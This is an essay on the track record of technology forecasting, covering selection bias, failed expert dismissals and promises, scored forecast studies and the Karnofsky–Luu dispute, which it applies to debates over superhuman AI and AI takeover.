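People who worry about AI takeover have also predicted technologies that failed to arrive. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty. Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought somebody was virtually certain to misuse it. He wanted superhuman AI to come first because he saw it as the only protection. Garfinkel says this was a large part of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky still works on the dangers of AI.

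Garfinkel thinks the episode resembles Yudkowsky's current belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon bring disaster. Garfinkel concludes that people should take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously but give his probabilities no more weight than those of other thoughtful people who have studied the subject for a long time.

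The essay also shows how Yudkowsky went wrong. He remembered a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which pointed to nanotechnology in about 2035. He set it aside because it was older than the scanning tunnelling microscope and the letters "IBM" that researchers had spelled out with xenon atoms. He thought the surest sign that nanotechnology was near was the "artificial atom", a tiny trap in which electrons behave much as they do in a real atom. But a demonstration is good evidence only if it includes the hard part. Demonstrations were the best guide to flight in the 1890s, when Lilienthal's glider carried a man. The xenon atoms were only resting on a very cold surface, and an artificial atom does nothing to join real ones together. Yudkowsky also mentioned probes that had recently formed chemical bonds, which was more relevant, but forming a bond is a long way from building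 a machine.

One commenter on Garfinkel's post compared it to digging up a school essay, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Yudkowsky had made fun of the forecast in a 2021 dialogue about "a certain teenaged futurist" who expected nanotechnological war before 2015. He wrote that this young man had at least been plainly wrong in a way he could notice. Another commenter answered that disowning a prediction does not remove it from the record. Garfinkel rejected the school essay comparison because few people of that age start an organisation and devote years of work to a disaster they expect within a decade.

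Others objected that a list of failures would mislead people, even though Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he chose the examples, and that the post did too little to support its main conclusion.

The best reply was that people who open up a new subject will always have a mixed record, because they have to make bold claims and some will be wrong. Yudkowsky was among the first to argue that superhuman AI would be dangerous, and many researchers now agree. On this view, we should use his work to decide which ideas deserve attention and not worry much about his exact numbers. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually original but replied that originality and good calibration are different skills. Garfinkel is right, and calibration matters in practice. Someone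 who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and someone who puts it at 99% would probably both fund AI safety research, but they would disagree about whether anything else is worth funding.

Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would come suddenly and soon, that people would misuse it, and that the result would be extinction. Because the predicted machines never arrived, only the date has been tested, and nobody knows whether he was right about what they would do. His record on nanotechnology is therefore a reason to doubt his dates and his confidence, but it is little evidence about whether superhuman AI would be dangerous. He and Soares now decline to give a date.

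### How self-driving cars changed sides

Around 2020 a sceptic could have listed self-driving cars with fusion as a technology that had failed to arrive. Audi had said in 2014 that it would have driverless cars by 2016, and other companies made similar promises. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen have passed their deadlines, and he counts none of those as fulfilled. General Motors closed its driverless taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a little over a year after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along the road.

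But anyone in San Francisco can now order a driverless taxi. At the start of 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served five American metropolitan areas, had annual revenue of about $350 million and planned to add five more cities that year. Brooks cites an estimate that it had 1,836 cars in August 2025, fewer than one for every 100,000 cars in the United States. Amazon's Zoox carried passengers in small parts of two cities. Tesla had a few dozen cars in Austin, and an employee rode along with paying customers.

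In 2018 Brooks forecast that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but doesn't count it, because people at a control centre can help the cars on request. The original promise was a car that needed no human help, and much of the expected saving depended on that.

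During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions while they waited for human help. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests piled up. Waymo also pays people around $20 a time to do small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

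In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a Hacker News discussion started by calvinfo, one reader accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" to make his forecasts come out right. The reader cited official figures for 2024, in which Waymo's cars went about 10,000 miles between disengagements. Another commenter replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so remote advice does not count, and that the companies keep the frequency of such advice secret. The critic had not known this, and agreed that a car needing help every ten or twenty minutes would not really be driving itself.

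The same critic's stronger example was Brooks's 2018 prediction that nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home before 2026. Brooks has since ruled out small four-legged robots, partly because they are unsafe near children, a condition the forecast did not include. One defender thought the forecast had obviously meant a useful household robot, and another said that these machines charge through clutter instead of going around it. The critic's reading and the defenders' reading are both reasonable, which is why forecasters shouldn't grade their own predictions. Brooks does mark himself down in places and says he was a little too optimistic overall, though that is an easy admission for a well-known sceptic.

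Brooks seems right that the companies have not delivered what they promised in 2017, and his critics seem right that his own forecast was too pessimistic about what passengers would be able to buy. In the argument about AI, sceptics can therefore cite the missed dates for these taxis, while their opponents can cite Brooks's 2032 forecast as a failed dismissal.

Remote help from a control centre hardly matters to a taxi passenger, but it matters a great deal for AI takeover, because an AI that regularly needs people to rescue it cannot easily do without them. People who watch for dangerous AI should therefore ask, as Brooks does, whether a system relies on hidden human help, even if they think he is too strict about taxis.

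### Which of these obstacles could stop superhuman AI?

A law of physics is the least likely obstacle to superhuman AI. Human brains prove that matter can be as intelligent as a person, and there is no good reason to think that evolution reached the limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's point that evolution can only make small changes to existing designs applies to brains at least as well as to cells.

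A missing component is much more plausible. Newport makes this kind of claim when he says that larger language models will not be enough, and fusion shows how long such a gap can last while the main measure keeps improving. Smalley's short list also has a counterpart in AI, since methods that worked for Go may not carry over to work where nobody can tell for years whether a decision was good. Outsiders have to look at what AI systems still fail to do, because they cannot settle the matter by counting past technologies.

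Cost could delay superhuman AI. Brooks notes that training a leading model already costs billions of dollars and takes enormous amounts of electricity. But unlike a reactor or a Concorde, which needs new materials for each unit, a trained model can be copied for almost nothing, and the company then pays only to run it. High costs might therefore delay the first superhuman AI for years, but they would do less to stop it from spreading afterwards.

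Weak demand looks unlikely to prevent advanced AI. Most people had little need for a flying car because they already had cars and airliners, but an AI that could do nearly all intellectual work better than people would have customers in every industry. The closest parallel to Concorde would be if cheaper, narrower systems did most of the work that people will pay for, and investors lost interest in building more capable ones.

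Regulation could stop superhuman AI, or slow it down as it slowed nuclear power. If governments blocked it because they feared a takeover, the prediction that it would arrive would be wrong because the warnings about it had succeeded. The same people might well have made both the prediction and the warnings.

Predictions of AI capable of a takeover may be wrong only about the dates, as predictions of self-driving taxis were and those of fusion may prove to be. A delay would be valuable because it would give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems. But unless somebody used that time, a takeover would be no less likely once the systems arrived.

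## What can a hand-picked case prove?

Powered flight arrived after Newcomb had ruled it out, so experts' dismissals are not always right. Their promises don't always come true either, since fusion power has still not arrived more than seventy years after Bhabha predicted it within twenty. But neither case shows how often experts are wrong, and a longer list is no better if people made it by looking for failures. To get a rate, we have to divide the failed dismissals by all the dismissals, or the failed promises by all the promises, and people who cite these cases hardly ever give the total.

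Readers can easily overlook that a list of examples leaves out the total number of cases. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a long list of real cardiologists who performed needless surgery for money, harassed their staff or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. The blog's author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, then admits that he picked the profession more or less at random and that, as far as he knows, cardiologists are as ethical as anyone else. There are so many cardiologists that a motivated writer will not run out of examples. He adds that most people who hear about police brutality every week could not say whether the United States has 100,000 police officers or a million, although the same number of incidents would mean a rate ten times lower if there were a million.

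### Dismissed or not, arrived or not

We can sort technologies by whether experts dismissed them and whether they arrived:

| | Arrived | Has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts dismissed it** | Powered flight, nuclear energy, champion-level Go | Perpetual motion, cold fusion |
| **Experts did not dismiss it** | Colour television | Fusion power |

People who take AI takeover seriously quote the top left cell, and sceptics mostly quote the bottom right. The other two cells contain the forecasts that experts got right. These make less interesting stories, as with engineers' correct prediction of colour television.

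The cell for rightly dismissed ideas probably has many entries. In May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining attempts to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*, reports that the ban also covered perpetual motion and dividing any angle into three equal parts. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on circle-squaring since 1686. The final prompt for the ban came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who believed that the square root of a number is one eighth of it.

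The academicians could not prove that any of these things was impossible. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual motion, until the 1840s, and Ferdinand Lindemann completed the proof that the circle cannot be squared in 1882. The Academy instead cited more than seventy years of experience showing that criticising false solutions was useless. It was right about all of these things, although it had no better proof than Newcomb had about flight.

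Patent examiners have continued to receive applications for perpetual motion machines ever since. *Inoperability*, a chapter on American patent law, says the patent office rejects inventions that contradict accepted science, and cites an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input". Public Radio Tulsa reports that the office still requires a model only for perpetual motion machines. Cold fusion had more credible backers in Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, two respected chemists who announced in March 1989 that they had produced fusion in a jar of heavy water at room temperature. Most physicists dismissed the claim within months because other laboratories could not reproduce it, and nobody has built a working device since.

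The astronomer Carl Sagan had this cell in mind when he wrote that people laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the clown." Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes* traces the remark to his book *Broca's Brain*. The extract on QuoteWise shows that he was answering people who defend fringe beliefs by pointing to geniuses who were once ridiculed. Columbus was an odd choice, because his critics were right that Asia was too far away to reach by sailing west. He would have run out of food if he had not reached the Americas first.

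Counting the cases in each of the four cells is harder than finding examples. The Academy's 300 papers could count as 300 correct dismissals or as one. "Experts dismissed it" could mean that most experts did or that at least one did, and Langley and Bell both thought flight was possible. Technologies also move between cells. Flight was in the same cell as perpetual motion until December 1903, so any count made today will treat some dismissals as correct that later turn out to be wrong.

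### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose inventors propose 200 technologies, of which 40 eventually arrive. Experts dismiss 10 of those 40 and 120 of the 160 that never arrive.

| | Arrived | Did not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dismissed** | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| **Not dismissed** | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Only 10 of the 130 dismissed technologies arrive, or 7.7%, compared with 20% of all 200. Those 10 are still enough to fill a book about foolish experts in which every story is true, and its readers could wrongly conclude that dismissed technologies usually arrive.

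The likelihood ratio measures how much we should learn from a dismissal. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the technology will arrive:

- Experts dismiss 10 of the 40 technologies that arrive, or 25%.
- They dismiss 120 of the 160 that do not, or 75%.
- The likelihood ratio is 25% ÷ 75% = 1/3.

Before anyone asks the experts, the odds of arrival are 40 to 160, or 1 to 4. An expert dismissal multiplies those odds by 1/3, which gives 1 to 12, or one chance in 13, the same 7.7%.

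If the experts had instead dismissed only 5 of the 160 technologies that never arrived, the book would contain the same ten failed dismissals, but 10 of the 15 dismissed technologies, or 67%, would have arrived. A reader couldn't tell from the ten stories which of the two cases was true.

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that it is "very often the case" that important technologies still seem decades away five years before they appear. This claim about frequency covers only the technologies that arrived, the left-hand column of the table. It could be true of all 40 even if most dismissed technologies never arrived. If experts had dismissed all 200 technologies, for example, only 20% of the dismissed technologies would have arrived.

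If experts dismissed successful technologies as often as failed ones, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and we would learn nothing from a dismissal. Yudkowsky's argument is close to this, since he thinks "fifty years" expresses the same state of mind whether the technology is near or far. He and a defender of the experts therefore disagree about whether experts dismiss failed technologies more often than successful ones. A list of failed dismissals cannot settle this, because it leaves out the technologies that never came.

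Experts who dismissed everything would also have a good record. On his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval and gets the best score of anyone, though a rock with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" carved on it would do equally well. In the invented example, the rock would be right about 160 of the 200 technologies and the experts about only 150, even if we count each of the 70 they did not dismiss as a prediction that it would arrive. But the experts can still help us tell which technologies are more likely to arrive, because unlike the rock they don't dismiss them all. Alexander worries that real experts secretly follow the rock's rule. Someone who already gives a technology a one-in-a-thousand chance may then hear several experts agree and become even more certain that it won't arrive, although the experts were all using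 the same rule of thumb.

### The same sum for promises

In a MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a reader objected that AI has had "the exact opposite problem", because people had been calling it ten years away since before the reader was born. The reader and Yudkowsky can both be right, because people can call a technology imminent for decades and still call it remote shortly before it arrives.

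Promotion needs its own table, because a technology can have advocates and detractors at the same time. Nanofactories had Drexler and Smalley. Suppose that advocates promote 36 of the 40 technologies that arrive and 100 of the 160 that do not:

| | Arrived | Did not arrive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promoted** | 36 | 100 | 136 |
| **Not promoted** | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

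A sceptic now has a hundred failed promises to choose from, and can fairly say that promoted technologies usually fail. But 36 of the 136 promoted technologies arrive, or about 26%, compared with 20% of all 200 and about 6% of those that nobody promoted. Of the technologies that arrive, 90% were promoted, compared with 62.5% of those that fail, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.44. Promotion is therefore weak evidence that a technology will arrive, and most promises fail here only because most technologies do.

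Superhuman AI has both promoters and detractors. If promotion and dismissal are independent within each column, 9 of the technologies that arrive get both, and so do 75 of those that do not. A technology that gets both then has a 9 in 84 chance of arriving, or about 11%. The two are probably connected, though, because experts rarely bother to dismiss something that nobody is promoting.

### Why the famous cases are unrepresentative

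Selection bias is the distortion that arises when people choose or remember cases because of how they turned out. Yudkowsky has given one of the clearest explanations of it himself, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky's answer to how likely the coin is to favour heads is that it could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker decided what to report. For three possible speakers, the sums come out as follows:

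| How the speaker decides what to report | Chance that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| Chooses three flips in advance and reports how they landed | 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Names every flip that came up heads | 6% |

A writer who looks for failed dismissals and stops after finding a few is like someone who sets out to name three coin flips that landed heads. The report is true, but it should barely change anyone's mind about whether the coin is fair.

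Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore all unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows a dispute well, including the best arguments for their own side, should still count an awkward fact against that side. He also describes the theory that trials work because two biased sides will together bring out everything relevant. The AI debate doesn't work this way. Sceptics could cite dismissals that were right and their opponents could cite promises that came true, but both sides prefer stories about people who were badly wrong because accurate forecasts are dull.

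Even an unbiased writer would find an unrepresentative set of stories. We remember that Newcomb doubted flying machines because people later built them. If nobody had, his essay would be as obscure as the academicians' reports refuting circle-squarers. This is called survivorship bias, because only the cases that pass some test remain to be counted. It affects promises too. Once a promise comes true, the technology becomes ordinary and people forget it was promised, while most failed promises were never interesting enough to remember. Flying cars are an exception because they are fun to picture. Wording is selected in a similar way, which is presumably why Kelvin's fake quotation is better known than his real letter.

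Hindsight bias makes the past look more predictable than it was. Yudkowsky points out that we now know which events were signs that flight or nuclear energy was near, but people at the time did not. This is a reason to judge the experts less harshly. Lilienthal's photographs look decisive to us partly because we know what came next. One safeguard is to look for people who made the same judgment before the outcome was known. Chanute published his hopeful survey in 1894, so hindsight isn't the only reason Newcomb looks careless.

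### Aird's objection

Aird applied the point about selection to AI in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, his 2020 reply to Ord and Yudkowsky. He noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all used the same four cases (Rutherford's speech, Fermi's "remote possibility", the surprise of Hiroshima and Wilbur Wright's fifty years). He guessed at three explanations, any of which would bias the sample: they had looked for examples that suited their argument, they already knew some from earlier searches, or they knew many forecasts and mentioned the ones that fitted.

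In a footnote, Aird compares two extreme hypotheses, that experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time and that they are right 1% of the time. People looking for mistakes would be almost equally likely to find four good examples under either hypothesis, so finding four is hardly evidence for one over the other. If experts had made 1,000 dismissals and were right 99% of the time, we would expect about ten failures, with about a 99% chance of at least four. If they were right 1% of the time, we would expect about 990 failures, and at least four would be practically certain, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

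Four failed dismissals would be much stronger evidence that experts are unreliable if somebody had drawn them at random. The chance of all four failing would be 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, if experts are right 99% of the time, and about 96% if they are right 1% of the time. One commenter defended small samples by pointing out how much we learn about the weight of jelly babies from weighing one. Aird agreed, but answered that it matters more whether the sample is representative. Rutherford's dismissal was not picked at random, as the jelly baby would need to be.

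Aird's argument depends on there being many dismissals to search through. If experts had made only 100, and were right 99% of the time, the chance of four or more failures would be less than 2%, so finding four would be strong evidence against them. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a related point in the comments. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies surprised almost the whole world, however anyone chose the examples. Aird thought this was a good point that he should have included. But like Yudkowsky's "very often", Kokotajlo's 2% is a share of the technologies that arrived. It gives a minimum for how often we should expect an important technology to surprise us when it arrives, but doesn't measure how often dismissed technologies arrive.

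Aird also tentatively suggests that writers may keep returning to the same murky cases because clear ones are hard to find. That seems unlikely, since Bohr's 1936 address is a clearer failure than Rutherford's speech and has been in print for ninety years. Later writers more likely took their examples from earlier ones, since Clarke was already using Newcomb and Rutherford in 1962.

One defense of Ord and Yudkowsky is that they only wanted to show that experts can be wrong, which a biased sample is enough to do. Aird largely accepts this defense. He says that they sometimes claim no more than this, and that the cases should matter to anyone who starts out thinking experts are almost certainly right, as he suspects many people do.

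Citing famous failed dismissals works against someone who treats a denial as a guarantee. It does not establish any particular probability, because four failures in ten thousand dismissals would show that certainty is unjustified just as well as four in ten. A person could accept every famous case and still put the chance of superhuman AI at one in ten thousand. To argue with that person, Ord and Yudkowsky need evidence about AI itself or about how often dismissals fail.

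### Why a 7.7% chance can justify precautions

Suppose experts have dismissed a technology, and it has a 7.7% chance of arriving in the invented world. Most people would call that unlikely, but Rabi's answer to Fermi applies almost unchanged. How much we should spend on preparing depends on what preparation would save.

Suppose preparing for any one technology would prevent $13 billion of damage if that technology arrived. Someone who prepared for all 130 of the dismissed technologies would waste the money spent on the 120 that didn't arrive and prevent $130 billion of damage from the ten that did. That averages $1 billion per technology, so preparing is worthwhile if it costs less than that, or one thirteenth of the damage it would prevent, even though the preparation would be wasted twelve times out of thirteen.

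The calculation is less favourable to precautions than it looks, for two reasons. The 7.7% is an average over technologies as different as flight and perpetual motion, so it doesn't justify spending that share on preparing for perpetual motion. The figure is also only the chance that a technology arrives. If one arrival in ten did the damage, preparing would be worth a tenth as much.

Reasoning from the size of the loss has a more general problem. If the loss is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any expense, and somebody who predicts extinction from cold fusion could make the same demand. Asking for evidence that the probability is more than a token one, and that the precaution would reduce it, avoids this problem. Ten striking failures are not enough evidence for the probability and no evidence about whether a precaution would work. Knowing how often forecasts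 fail when nobody has picked them for their outcomes would help in estimating the probability.

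## How accurate are technology forecasts when all of them are counted?

Researchers can avoid hand-picking cases by scoring every forecast in a document published before the outcomes were clear. The best-known such document is *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. They listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel judged the whole list and found that fewer than half of the forecasts were good and timely.

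In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale ("Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops", "What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. Business computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes were among the highest-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were near the bottom.

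Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive, they were hugely overconfident. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading, but thinks a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, counts against it. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows odds as high as 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than that.

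About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication came true, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggests that by 1967 computers and communications equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper for long enough that forecasters could extend the trend.

### What counts as coming true

Other researchers have scored larger or more varied sets of forecasts, using different standards of success. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 300 dated forecasts. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

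*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy funded the study and chose the documents, which included *The Year 2000* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts but could determine the outcomes of only 435, of which 128 were about technology.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a much easier test. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. A technology passed if any country had a fully tested prototype, an experimental version in use, or a product for sale.

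| Study | Forecasts | Judges | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 1 to 10 years ahead | Analysts at a consulting firm | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Analysts at a consulting firm | 14% |
| Mullins | Technology, 10 or more years ahead | Analysts at the same firm | 37% |
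| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Ten senior US Army scientists | 76% |

Much of the military forecasters' high score probably comes from the easy test, which flying cars would pass because they exist. Mullins uses the same example to explain the distinction, since a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true but one that they would be commonplace by then did not. The military list also included many sensors, networks and computer systems. Forecasts about information technology scored 87%, compared with 65% for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright found a gap in the same direction.

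Long-range technology forecasts scored 14% in one study and 37% in another. Both studies used the same easy test, so the gap probably has more to do with the choice of documents. In Mullins's data, 34 of 65 forecasts from two NASA reports were right, compared with 10 of 61 from expert panels. All but one of the panel forecasts came from a 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, another American think tank. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead did no worse than ten-year ones. Accuracy rates for technology forecasts depend so much on the document and the test that there is no single rate we could apply to superhuman AI.

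### Whether and when

A forecaster can be wrong about whether a technology will arrive or only about when. Mullins's figures let us separate the two kinds of error for 423 forecasts, after the analysts had dropped 12 with extreme errors in their dates:

| Outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Happened at about the predicted time | 152 | 36% |
| Happened, but clearly earlier or later | 84 | 20% |
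| Had not happened | 187 | 44% |

Among the events that did happen, forecasters had guessed too early about as often as too late, and Fye and colleagues found the same balance in their own set. This comparison leaves out the 187 events that had not happened, because they have no date to compare with the forecast. Forecasters had expected too much or too soon in all of those cases. If half of the 84 mistimed events came late, about 229 of the 271 failures, or 85%, came from expecting too much or too soon, so the even split in timing does not show that forecasters are unbiased. Fewer than a third of these forecasts were about technology, though, and a forecast about population or the economy can fail because a number was slightly off.

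The expert forecasts, nearly all from RAND, show both kinds of error. Only 19 of the 58 in the trimmed set had come true, but on average those 19 did so about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. A sceptic could cite the 39 that had not happened and an opponent could cite some of the 19, although almost the same people made both sets of forecasts. Vague wording may explain part of the six years. For example, one forecast was that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, a description that seems to fit the bazooka of 1942.

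Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's later figures do not support the claim about experts. About a third of the events that experts predicted had happened, compared with two thirds of those predicted by extending numerical trends. However, the two groups were predicting different things, and population growth is easier to predict than a new weapon.

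All these studies share a weakness that may make forecasters look more over-optimistic than they are. A forecaster who lists technologies that will arrive is not marked wrong for leaving out others that did arrive. Kott and Perconti consider this a far more serious limitation than the vagueness of old forecasts or the subjectivity of judges.

Two studies looked for advances that forecasters had missed. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies that the magazine had not picked also exceeded $10 billion, three of them with sales above $100 billion. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, reviewed a 2001 panel's predictions about Alzheimer's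 disease and heart disease. A new group of clinicians judged 15 of the 17 predictions to be close to correct or at least in the right direction. The other two were wrong, and the panel had also missed three breakthroughs.

In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay compares the Hudson Institute's forecasts with the world thirty years later. He observes that anyone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, also accepts that technology forecasts are usually far too optimistic, but names computers and wireless telephones as exceptions.

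Muehlhauser has suggested that the two errors come from different groups of people. His impression in *Futurism's Track Record* is that respectable opinion almost always massively underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility much better but expect things too soon. This would explain why both sides of the AI debate have so many good examples. However, he based this impression on wide reading rather than a count, and the Hudson Institute's forecast of human hibernation shows that futurists also misjudge what is feasible.

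### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to answer people who dismiss long-range thinking about AI on the grounds that past thinkers predicted the future badly. He commissioned Arb, a small research firm, to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) explains that he chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and that they are famous for their stories rather than for being right.

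Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. According to Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, raters gave two points for a clear success, one for an ambiguous case or near miss, and none for a clear failure. Karnofsky found that, for predictions at least thirty years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. He called the overall record mediocre but not hopeless. Arb concluded that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" (Leech 2022, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*).

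The software engineer Dan Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found much lower accuracy. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Of those he could score, he judged 10% of Patrick Dixon's to be right, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's. Luu got the 7% by checking the list cited in a widely repeated article, which had credited Kurzweil with 127 successes in 147 predictions, or 86%.

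The two samples contain different people, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Karnofsky also considered Kurzweil. Using two earlier assessments of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, he thought the record was somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Judges of old predictions often disagree. Arb's raters marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected, reasonably, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. When Spicer had a language model rescore one of Asimov's articles, it agreed with Arb's raters on only seven of the ten predictions that could be matched to theirs.

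Karnofsky and Luu also want different things from a forecaster. Karnofsky is satisfied that people who were barely trying made some surprising predictions that came true. He thinks forecasts about AI would deserve serious attention even if they were only as good as Asimov's. Luu wants to know which methods are reliable enough for people deciding what to work on now, and he finds that most futurists apply one big idea to every subject. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year annually and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year annually. Luu puts the actual annual growth at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

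The people Luu rates more highly, such as the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their subjects in depth. But he chose them from memory because he already thought they had done well, and he admits this may bias the comparison.

Neither assessment could measure how hard the predictions were. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives this as one reason he learned so little from past forecasts. Most forecasters never said how confident they were, and nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time for comparison. Heinlein's successes include predictions such as there being no time travel. Luu gives a perfect score to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's bold claims, a strategy similar to that of Alexander's rock.

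Karnofsky's evidence is good enough to support his modest conclusion that thinking about the distant future is not a waste of time. That conclusion is compatible with Luu's evidence, which is a good reason not to rely on a confident forecast just because its author is a famous futurist.

### Sudden jumps

Forecasters who extend a trend will be badly wrong if progress suddenly jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searched the history of technology for such jumps. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions and ended up with usable data on 38 trends, such as the length of bridges and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

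AI Impacts measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a technology stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year, and five years later a new version reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would normally take 100 years but took five, so the jump is 95 years. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines a jump as large if it is at least 100 years, and as robust if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

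*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that produced large and robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one of these jumps, and the average rate was about one jump per trend every thousand years.

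The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so 32% is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere counted big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. He supposed that about a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the 50.

Powered flight did not begin with a jump in speed. The Wrights' machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Between 1903 and 1976, only one airspeed record was more than ten years ahead of the trend. It was set in 1956 and was 19 years ahead. The non-stop Atlantic crossing of 1919 was 351 years ahead of the trend in crossing speed, but only because aircraft had been improving for sixteen years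 before they could fly the 1,600 miles and be compared with ships.

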